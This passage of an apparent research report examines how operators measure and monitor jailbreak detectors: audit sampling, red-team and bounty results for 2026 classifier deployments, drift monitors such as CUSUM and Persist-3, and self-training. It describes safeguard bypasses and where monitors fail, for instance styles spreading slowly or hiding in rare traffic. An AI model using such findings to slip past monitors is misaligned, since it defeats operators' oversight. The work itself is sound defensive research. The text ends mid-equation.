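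An operator can run a new detector on the same traffic as the old one without letting its output affect users, which is often called a shadow deployment. Reviewers can then concentrate on the prompts where the two detectors disagree. If the detectors made their errors independently, the operator could also use the overlap in what they catch to estimate how many jailbreaks both miss. For example, if the old detector catches 900 jailbreaks, the new one catches 950, and 855 of these are the same, the operator knows of 995 jailbreaks. The estimated total is 900 × 950 / 855 = 1,000, so both detectors missed an estimated 5.

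But detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same jailbreaks. Suppose there are 1,000 jailbreaks and the two detectors together catch 960, including 890 that both catch. The formula gives a total of 961, so the operator would conclude that only one jailbreak had escaped both detectors, when 40 had. Comparing different types of detector should reduce this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

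### How many prompts an audit must label

Labelling a random sample of traffic is the most direct way to estimate both error rates, but the sample has to be very large. To see m missed jailbreaks on average, reviewers must label

n = m / (π·FNR)

prompts, where FNR is the false negative rate. The table assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak.

| False negative rate | Prompts per missed jailbreak | Prompts for five misses, on average | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one |
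|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 5.5% | 18,200 | 91,000 | 54,500 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

Labelling 91,000 prompts at 30 seconds each would take one person about 19 working weeks. Five misses would still give only a rough estimate of the false negative rate, with a 95% range of about 2% to 13%. The sample would be more useful for detecting a large decline in performance. A detector with a false negative rate of 0.2% would miss about 0.2 jailbreaks in such a sample, so five misses would be strong evidence that it had become worse.

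Labelling errors make the task harder. If reviewers wrongly label one benign prompt in 1,000 as a jailbreak, the sample will contain about 91 of these mistakes and only five real misses. Someone would have to check every apparent miss again.

An operator can avoid most of this work by sampling prompts that scored just below the threshold. In the last month of the test by Piet and colleagues, the frozen detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 2.5% at 1%. On a service with 1,000 jailbreaks among 1,000,000 daily prompts, about 9,000 prompts would score between those two thresholds, including 30 jailbreaks missed at the 0.1% rate. To find five misses, reviewers would read about 1,500 prompts instead of 91,000. But they would never see the other 25 missed jailbreaks, which score lower and are likely to include any completely unfamiliar style.

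In 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful offline classifiers, alongside its real-time ones, to look for jailbreaks. The offline classifiers can find jailbreaks that the faster ones missed, but jailbreaks that get past both remain uncounted.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published more of these measurements than the other companies discussed here. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that a prototype of the company's first Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and was about as robust on synthetic tests, but the thousands of hours of red-teaming were done on the prototype. According to Anthropic, the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal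 jailbreak.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared their own version of these classifiers with three newer designs. All four target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers received eight questions, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

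| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
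| Probe, then a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

They ran the design with the probe silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which would be a drop of about seven-eighths. But they also ran their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The new design's largest improvement was in how little compute it uses.

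The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. The protected model changed too, although they argue that this matters much less than the classifier.

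Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious vulnerability, but the person who found it reported spending 30 hours. The total includes the hours of everyone who found nothing, so a determined attacker who happens to try the right approach may need much less time.

Results also depend on who is attacking. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the system with two text classifiers to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, which testing the classifier alone would not reveal.

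### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested several differences between training data and production traffic, all in cybersecurity. They trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new prompts of both kinds and on three kinds of attack absent from training. The table shows the share of attacks missed by the simple averaging probe, the redesigned probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

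| Kind of attack | In the probes' training data? | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long inputs | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreak methods | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that a language model rewrote as stories | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

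The selected probe takes weighted averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest one, which avoids the dilution that makes the averaging probe fail. It needed no long inputs in training. An ordinary attention probe also worked when trained on long inputs, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe's results didn't depend only on whether a style of attack was in its training data, however. It missed over a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which were in the training data, but only 2.4% of published jailbreaks, which weren't. It did worst on the rewritten stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Some of the recorded misses may be labelling errors.

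The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, seven times the 0.1% target that Cunningham and colleagues used. Kramár and colleagues found that sending uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large.

These findings informed the probes Google uses in its Gemini products, but they don't measure how those deployed probes perform. The researchers could test for false alarms on real user traffic, nearly all of it benign, but to test for misses they used attacks that experts had collected or a program had generated.

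### Launches, updates and system cards in 2026

The public record for Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly an operator can change a detector. The model launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries above. SecurityWeek reported that a bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak.

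Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. This is a true positive rate for one known technique, so it doesn't show how many other jailbreaks get through or whether anyone else had used the technique before Amazon reported it.

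Operators and outsiders may disagree about what counts as a miss. Anthropic considered the Amazon case borderline because less capable models could do the same work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an earlier claim that the company rejected. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets a 0. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the detector still misses it, so fewer severe reports wouldn't necessarily mean that the detector was catching more.

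In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology classifier that reduced the number of requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The original classifier had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new one "would still generally trigger" on harmful and high-risk research requests, but did not report how many of these either classifier missed. Counting blocked requests is easier because it needs no labels.

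Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives more evidence on the cybersecurity detector, a probe followed by a text classifier. The detector scored at the ceiling of a test of harmful requests. It also blocked fewer defensive coding sessions than Fable 5's detector did, in a sample of real traffic graded by a language model. For another comparison, of requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. This is an efficient way to find relevant requests, but the sample would exclude any that the probes missed.

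Anthropic also used an automated attacker, which could make up to 400 calls per task, see when it had been blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the system and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. They reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic found that one was permitted work and the other ten consisted of separate requests that its policy allows. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit with help from a weaker model, so a detector can judge each conversation correctly under the policy and still fail to prevent an exploit.

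A test of 6,500 requests is too small to find rare failures. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for the oldest Constitutional Classifiers, we would expect it to find only about 0.12 serious vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different subjects and defined success differently. Still, finding none would be unsurprising even for a system that large bounty programmes had broken several times.

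OpenAI's announcements mainly describe how its models behave. OpenAI added activation-based classifiers for GPT-5.6 and used automated red-teaming to improve their coverage of universal jailbreaks. It then reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from production and red-teaming. Both results are about the model's responses. More refusals make missed jailbreaks less harmful, but the classifiers may still miss just as many.

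### The missing figure

None of these papers, announcements and system-card results gives a detector's miss rate on real traffic, either at one date or over time. Operators may measure it privately, and companies not discussed here may have published figures. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the five-point loss Piet and colleagues measured over nine months is typical of deployed detectors or far below what is typical. They also can't tell whether a fall in refusals came from better classification or from letting more attacks through. Red-teaming provides some evidence on the second question, but only for the attacks testers try.

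A miss rate for a deployed product would also describe a series of detectors rather than a single fixed one. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier about three weeks after launch and its biology classifier about two months after launch. For a product updated this often, it would be useful to measure how long each new jailbreak works before an update blocks it. Bug reports can date the end of that period fairly well, but the start is harder to date because someone may have been using the jailbreak for weeks before anyone reported it.

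Operators could run an old detector on each month's newly confirmed jailbreaks and publish the overall share it misses. This wouldn't require labelling millions of prompts, because they already collect confirmed jailbreaks from bounties, red teams and offline classifiers. The true miss rate could well be higher, since the test would leave out jailbreaks that nobody had found. The monthly figure would still show whether the old detector was getting worse on jailbreaks known to the operator, and it would do little to help attackers choose which styles to use.

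## Detecting drift in live traffic without labels

Correct labels for live prompts arrive late or never, so an operator who relies on labelled audits may learn of a new jailbreak style weeks after it appears. A drift monitor can reveal the change sooner because it needs no labels. It compares recent prompts with those from the time of calibration, usually by the detector's scores or the protected model's activations. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the monitor raises an alarm, and someone can read recent prompts to find out why.

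Many such differences are harmless. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls a shift malicious only if it makes the model perform worse. A school holiday can change what benign users ask without causing errors. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests directly for a rise in errors, but it needs true labels for at least some inputs. Without labels, a monitor can only measure the change itself or estimate the errors.

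### The sliding-window test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. To use it as a monitor, the operator first stores a set of detector scores from ordinary traffic. This reference stays frozen. The monitor keeps the most recent w scores in a sliding window, dropping the oldest each time a new one arrives, and after every prompt it calculates

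D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_ref(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. In the invented example below, the reference and the window each contain 100 scores, and 35 of the recent prompts use a new jailbreak style that the detector mostly scores high.

| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55% | 36% | 0.19 |
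| 0.10 | 85% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 95% | 65% | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 99% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If no other score gives a larger difference, D is 0.30. Whether that is unusual depends on how much D varies by chance. Leong runs the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, records the largest D in each, and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Using the largest value matters because the monitor recalculates D after every prompt, which creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm. In one of Leong's tests with a reference of 100 scores, the threshold was 0.292, so the example's D of 0.30 would barely trigger an alarm. With a less noisy reference of 500 scores, it was 0.187.

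The formula also limits what the test can detect. Suppose that a share ε of the window comes from a new style whose scores have the distribution F_new, and the rest still follows the reference. Apart from random variation,

D = ε · max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

The maximum can't exceed 1, so D can't exceed ε. With a threshold of 0.187, a new style would have to make up roughly a fifth of recent prompts before the monitor could detect it reliably. It would need an even larger share if its scores overlapped with those of ordinary prompts. If the detector scored the new style exactly like harmless text, D would stay near zero however common the style became.

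### Kernel and cumulative-sum monitors

A kernel test can detect changes that leave the scores alone. It compares embeddings, using a kernel k(x, y) that is 1 when two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 · average k between them

If recent prompts are as similar to the reference prompts as each group is to itself, the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but only 0.4 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. A new jailbreak style that fools the detector might still have unusual embeddings, so this test could in principle catch it, but a harmless new topic could also raise the result.

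The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, dates from 1950s quality control and suits small changes that last. Instead of judging one window at a time, it adds up evidence:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + s_t − κ)

where s_t is the latest score and κ is slightly above the normal average. G_t usually stays near zero, because ordinary scores are below κ on average, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a set limit. *SafeDream* (2026) applies a version of this formula to the successive turns of one conversation, so that several slightly suspicious messages can add up to an alarm. A traffic monitor applies it to successive prompts from all users.

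Suppose that harmless prompts score 0.05 on average, jailbreaks score 0.90, κ is 0.07 and the limit is 10. A harmless prompt lowers the running total by an average of 0.02, unless it is already zero, and a jailbreak raises it by 0.83. If jailbreaks make up 12% of traffic, the total rises by about 0.082 per prompt and reaches the limit after about 120 prompts. At 4%, it rises by about 0.014 per prompt and reaches the limit after about 700. Below about 2.4%, the total does not tend to rise. A lower κ would reduce this minimum share but make false alarms more likely.

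### Leong's tests

Leong tested the sliding-window monitor on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted sets. Leong ran every pairing of classifier and shifted set with 20 random seeds at each of two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

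A run counted as a success only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream with no shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 all failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream. The monitor never missed a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts, by which time about 40% of the window came from after the shift. The table gives the average delay for each combination, over both window sizes.

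| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrappers | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Machine-optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The two language models were slowest on rephrased and Singlish prompts, while DeBERTa was slowest on machine-optimised suffixes, so an operator can't assume that a monitor that works well with one classifier will work as well with another. Some of the shifts were also not quite what Leong intended. The model that rephrased the harmful prompts refused about 14% to 20% of the time, and its refusals stayed in the data. The test program cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long prompts the classifiers received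 only the harmless wrapper.

The public jailbreaks that Leong calls "temporal" aren't split by date. They come from three collections, and nothing shows that they are newer than the classifiers' training data. The shift in the stream was also abrupt. When Leong instead phased in rephrased prompts over 200 positions, the average detection delay for DeBERTa rose to 210 prompts, and one run in ten had no valid detection. Even this gradual shift was far faster than the style changes that Piet and colleagues studied over nine months.

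### Changed scores and lost accuracy

The 86.8% is the rate of detecting a change in the classifier's scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would produce a very large D and a quick alarm. If it missed them all, its scores might hardly change.

Leong tested something close to this second case with 22 harmful prompts whose machine-optimised suffixes made DeBERTa score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected them in 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts, and the monitor on its scores detected them in 14 of 40 runs. With only 22 prompts, even a clear change in scores was hard to detect, but the comparison suggests that a score monitor works worst on the attacks that fool its own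 classifier.

The kernel test avoids this problem in theory, and it detected the shift in all 120 of Leong's runs. But Leong tested it only on windows made up entirely of shifted prompts, which doesn't show that it could find a few jailbreaks among many harmless prompts.

Other researchers try to estimate errors instead. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct under the deployer's policy, then uses the estimates to correct verdicts and detect drift. Error estimates are closer to what an operator wants to know, but an estimator trained on old errors may miss the errors a new jailbreak style causes, for the same reasons that the classifier misses the style.

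### False alarms and small shifts

In the 800 runs, the false alarm rate per stream of 500 prompts ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with 1,000,000 prompts a day has 2,000 such streams, so at the same rates a monitor that covered all of them would raise between 40 and 190 false alarms a day. The operator could set a higher threshold or monitor a small sample of traffic, but either would delay the detection of real shifts.

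The harmless prompts in those tests all came from one dataset. When Leong added ordinary conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed these, the scores of the remaining prompts were still noticeably different. Setting a new threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the false alarm rate to 2.6%, so operators may have to recalibrate whenever their mix of traffic changes.

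For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which replaces old scores with newer ones so that gradual changes in benign use don't cause alarms. But a jailbreak style that spread slowly enough would also become part of the reference. A frozen reference avoids this by keeping the original scores.

Leong used a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores to find the smallest share of shifted prompts that each monitor could detect at least 80% of the time. The sliding-window test, with a window of 100, needed 20% of prompts to be shifted and had an average delay of 365 prompts. CUSUM needed 4%, with a delay of 931. When 12% of prompts were shifted, CUSUM detected every shift, after an average of 88 prompts, while the window test detected 55% of shifts and took an average of 1,421 prompts.

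CUSUM's advantage is plausible because it accumulates small amounts of evidence that a short window discards. But the 4% figure is probably optimistic for real traffic, because the simulation drew its scores from a simple bell-shaped distribution and started each monitor exactly when the shift began. Leong's two tests of CUSUM on mixed harmless traffic also contradict each other. In one, nearly every stream caused a false alarm, while in the other the false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong hasn't found the reason and doesn't claim that CUSUM is reliable on mixed traffic.

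### Correcting the threshold after an alarm

Detecting drift doesn't correct the classifier's decisions. Leong tried to adjust them without new labels by using conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels: "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The method uses calibration examples to choose the cut-off for including a label, aiming for the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

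Coverage can fall after a shift because the old calibration examples no longer resemble the traffic. The standard correction gives more weight to calibration examples that look like recent prompts. If p_old and p_new are the densities of the embeddings before and after the shift, example i gets the weight

w_i = p_new(x_i) / p_old(x_i)

Leong estimated this ratio by training a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. If the classifier can't tell whether an example is old or new, the example is about equally likely under both distributions, so its weight is near 1. An example that looks more like the new traffic than the old gets a higher weight.

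Reweighting didn't work for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples the simple classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore scored every calibration example as unlike the new prompts and gave each example the lowest permitted weight. Equal weights leave the relative importance of the examples unchanged, so the correction had almost no effect. On rephrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%.

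DeBERTa did better on rephrased prompts, where its coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. But on machine-optimised suffixes, reweighting recovered only 2 of the 32.5 points lost.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights made the old and new prompts overlap again. On the public jailbreaks, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong didn't measure coverage with this fix on the other shifts or report how often the system abstained by returning both labels. Some of the improvement could come from abstaining, because a set with both labels always counts as covering the correct one.

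The test also had a more basic problem. The correction is meant only for covariate shift, but all the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how the classifier scores harmful ones, so even accurate weights might not have given the right cut-off.

### Persist-3: testing for an unknown source of attacks

Qian and colleagues start from known attacks instead of ordinary traffic. Their monitor, Persist-3, receives a stream of attack prompts and tests whether any known source could have produced the recent ones. A source is one attack method used against one model. If an attacker switches from one known method to another, the distribution of prompts changes, but Persist-3 isn't supposed to raise an alarm, because the operator has already prepared for both.

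Persist-3 first summarises each prompt's activations in the protected model as at most 32 numbers. For every known source, it measures how far the prompt is from the source's average, allowing for how much that source's prompts normally vary. It then converts the distance into a conformal p-value. For source k, with n_k held-out prompts,

p_k(x) = (1 + number of held-out prompts at least as far from the average as x) / (n_k + 1)

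Suppose there are 99 held-out prompts and 4 of them are at least as far away as the new one. The p-value is then 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt comes from source k, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, apart from ties, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution, provided the held-out prompts and the new one are comparable draws from the same source.

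Leong also built a monitor from conformal p-values, which compares each score with those of harmless prompts and accumulates the evidence. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% for all four classifiers without separate tuning. But in a simulation with 20% contamination, it detected only 13% of shifts for Llama Guard, while the sliding-window test detected 97%.

One small p-value is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages over the last 10 prompts:

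C_k = (1/10) · Σ −log p_k(x)

A p-value of 0.05 contributes about 3.0 to this average, and prompts that come from source k contribute about 1 each. Persist-3 takes the smallest C_k over all the known sources and raises an alarm when this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose a monitor has two known sources, role-play and machine-optimised text, and uses the threshold of 2.556 from the researchers' main test. If C is 4.0 for role-play and 1.1 for machine-optimised text, the minimum is 1.1, which is below the threshold. The monitor raises no alarm because the recent prompts look like ordinary machine-optimised attacks. If a new method gives values of 4.0 and 3.2, the minimum is 3.2, and the monitor raises an alarm because neither source fits. The monitor must use the minimum because a prompt from one known source will usually look unusual when compared with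 the others.

### How well Persist-3 works

The main test used eleven attack methods and four models. In each round, Qian and colleagues treated one method as unknown and created streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to it halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known source. The 95% ranges are wide (34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW) because the test had only eleven methods.

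A longer memory helps because weak evidence can build up. Limiting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%. But a longer memory also lets false alarms build up. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, lengthening single-source streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised the false alarm rate from 0 to 14.8% for SR-DKW and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3.

Both monitors assume that attacks from one source arrive together, but a public service receives prompts from many attackers at once. Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 2.7% of streams when known sources alternated every 40 prompts, and on 61% when they alternated every five, because no single known source then matched a whole window. Mixing can also hide a new source. When known and unknown sources alternated every three prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during only 8% of the unknown segments. Persist-3 might work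 better on prompts from one suspicious account than on attacks pooled from many users.

Qian and colleagues also added each monitor to two existing guardrails, Prompt Guard 2 and the method from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tracks how a prompt's closest benign neighbours change from one layer of the model to the next. The guardrail judged each prompt as before, but after the monitor raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each combination blocked, assuming that escalation always prevents the harmful response.

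| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' detector | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points are less impressive than they look. Escalating more prompts can only increase the number of attacks blocked, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. For every 100 extra prompts escalated, the monitors stopped 5.3 to 7.7 successful attacks. But successful attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so escalating prompts at random might have done about as well. A fair test would compare Persist-3 with a simpler trigger that escalates equally often. The researchers tried a trigger based on each guardrail's own risk score, which stopped no additional attacks, but they calibrated it differently.

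### Why rare jailbreaks are hard to detect

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 jailbreaks among 1,000,000 daily prompts, jailbreaks make up 0.1% of traffic. The smallest share that the sliding-window test could detect in Leong's simulation was 200 times as large, and the smallest that CUSUM could detect was 40 times as large. A new style would start as a small fraction of that 0.1%. Even with jailbreaks at 0.1% of traffic, the running total in the CUSUM example above would fall by about 0.019 per prompt on average, so jailbreaks would have almost no effect on it.

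A larger window reduces the random variation in D. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives SR-DKW part of its name, shows how large it would have to be. If F is the true distribution and F_n the distribution of n independent scores,

P(max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The window needs about 1.8 million scores to keep random variation below 0.001 with 95% probability, even if the operator knows the reference distribution exactly. The service would collect these in about two days. But if the new style accounts for 11% of jailbreaks, enough to raise the miss rate to 5.5% in the earlier example, it makes up only 0.011% of traffic, and the window would need about 150 million scores, or five months of prompts.

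Even with that much data, the monitor couldn't distinguish a change in jailbreaks from a change in benign use. A shift of one prompt in a thousand from homework to creative writing could affect D as much as all the jailbreaks combined. Over five months, benign use would almost certainly change by more than that.

Jailbreaks are more common among the prompts that the detector flags than in traffic as a whole, so it can help to monitor only those prompts. In the earlier example, about half of them are jailbreaks. If the detector catches half of a new style, and that style grows to 20% of attacks, it will be about 5% of flagged prompts. That is slightly more than the minimum for CUSUM, provided that the new style's scores differ enough from those of other flagged prompts. But this approach can't find a style that the detector misses entirely. Monitoring the prompts just below the threshold wouldn't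 help much either, since only about 0.3% of them were missed jailbreaks in the earlier calculation.

Persist-3 avoids the problem of rarity because it assumes that every prompt in the stream is already known to be an attack. The tests by Qian and colleagues contain no benign prompts, so their false alarm rates don't apply to ordinary users. Most prompts in unfiltered traffic would probably look unlike any known attack, so Persist-3 might raise alarms almost constantly. An operator would need another detector to select the attacks first. Jailbreaks which that detector missed wouldn't reach Persist-3, so it could identify a new source only if the detector had already caught some of that source's attacks.

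Checking each prompt with a second classifier can work however rare attacks are. In Leong's test, GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe after a machine-optimised attack, and 7 of 1,000 benign prompts. If those rates held on the example service and the main detector missed 55 jailbreaks a day, the second classifier would catch about 46 of them, along with roughly 7,000 false alarms. It would probably catch fewer jailbreaks of a new style, because the attacks in this test were designed to fool DeBERTa rather than GPT-4o mini.

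## Retraining a detector on its own labels

A drift monitor can show that traffic has changed, but the detector still has to learn from the new prompts, and that normally takes labels. People can't label everything on the example service, which receives 7,000,000 prompts a week. Self-training avoids the problem by using the detector's own predictions as labels. People label an initial set of prompts, and the operator then repeats four steps each week:

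1. Run last week's detector on all of this week's prompts and record each prediction as the prompt's label.
2. Add the prompts, with these labels, to the training set.
3. Train a new detector on the enlarged set.
4. Deploy the new detector, which will label next week's prompts.

Nobody checks the labels, so the method depends on last week's detector being right about most of this week's prompts.

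### A slow shift and a jump

Suppose a single number x describes each prompt. Benign prompts lie between 0 and 2, and jailbreaks are spread evenly between 8 and 10. Training puts the cut-off halfway between the highest x with a benign label and the lowest x with a jailbreak label, so it starts at 5. The jailbreak range then moves down by 1 each week, while the benign range stays where it is.

| Week | Jailbreaks | Self-trained cut-off | Missed by self-trained detector | Missed by frozen detector | Cut-off after retraining |
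|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 9 | 5 | none | none | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | 4.5 | none | none | 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 7 | 4 | none | none | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 3.5 | none | half | 3 |

The jailbreaks never fall below the current cut-off, so every label is correct and each retraining lowers the cut-off further. The frozen detector keeps its cut-off of 5 and misses half the jailbreaks by the fourth week.

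Now suppose the jailbreaks move from 8–10 to 4–6 in a single week. The detector labels the half below 5 benign, so the benign labels now reach up to 5 and the jailbreak labels start there. The cut-off stays at 5 no matter how often the operator retrains, and the detector keeps missing half the jailbreaks.

A bigger shift in the jailbreaks does more damage. If they move to between 2.5 and 4.5, the detector labels them all benign. The lowest x with a jailbreak label is still 8, from the original data, so the new cut-off is (4.5 + 8)/2 = 6.25. The detector would then also miss jailbreaks between 5 and 6.25, which it used to catch. Retraining on human labels would have put the cut-off at 2.25. *ADAPT* calls the problem self-poisoning, in which a classifier trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

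### What the theory guarantees

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on the error of self-training when data change gradually. They study linear classifiers and train each new one only on the latest batch of data. Their result requires that some classifier of this type can separate the two classes well at every step, and that each class keeps the same share of the data. Within each class, inputs must also move by less than the margin γ, the distance that training tries to keep between the inputs and the decision boundary. If ρ is the farthest that any input moves in one step, then

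L_new ≤ [2 / (1 − ρ/γ)]·L_old + α* + sampling error

where L_old is the old classifier's loss on the old data and L_new is the new classifier's loss on the new data. The loss runs from 0 to 1 and counts inputs close to the boundary as partly wrong. α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could achieve on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks as the batch grows.

An input that the old classifier got right by a full margin stays on the correct side of the boundary if it moves by less than that margin. Most of the new labels are therefore right. Since some classifier fits the new data well, training on these mostly correct labels finds a good one.

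The trouble is that the bound multiplies the old loss at every step. After T rounds, the limit is

L_T ≤ β^(T+1)·(α_0 + sampling error), with β = 2 / (1 − ρ/γ)

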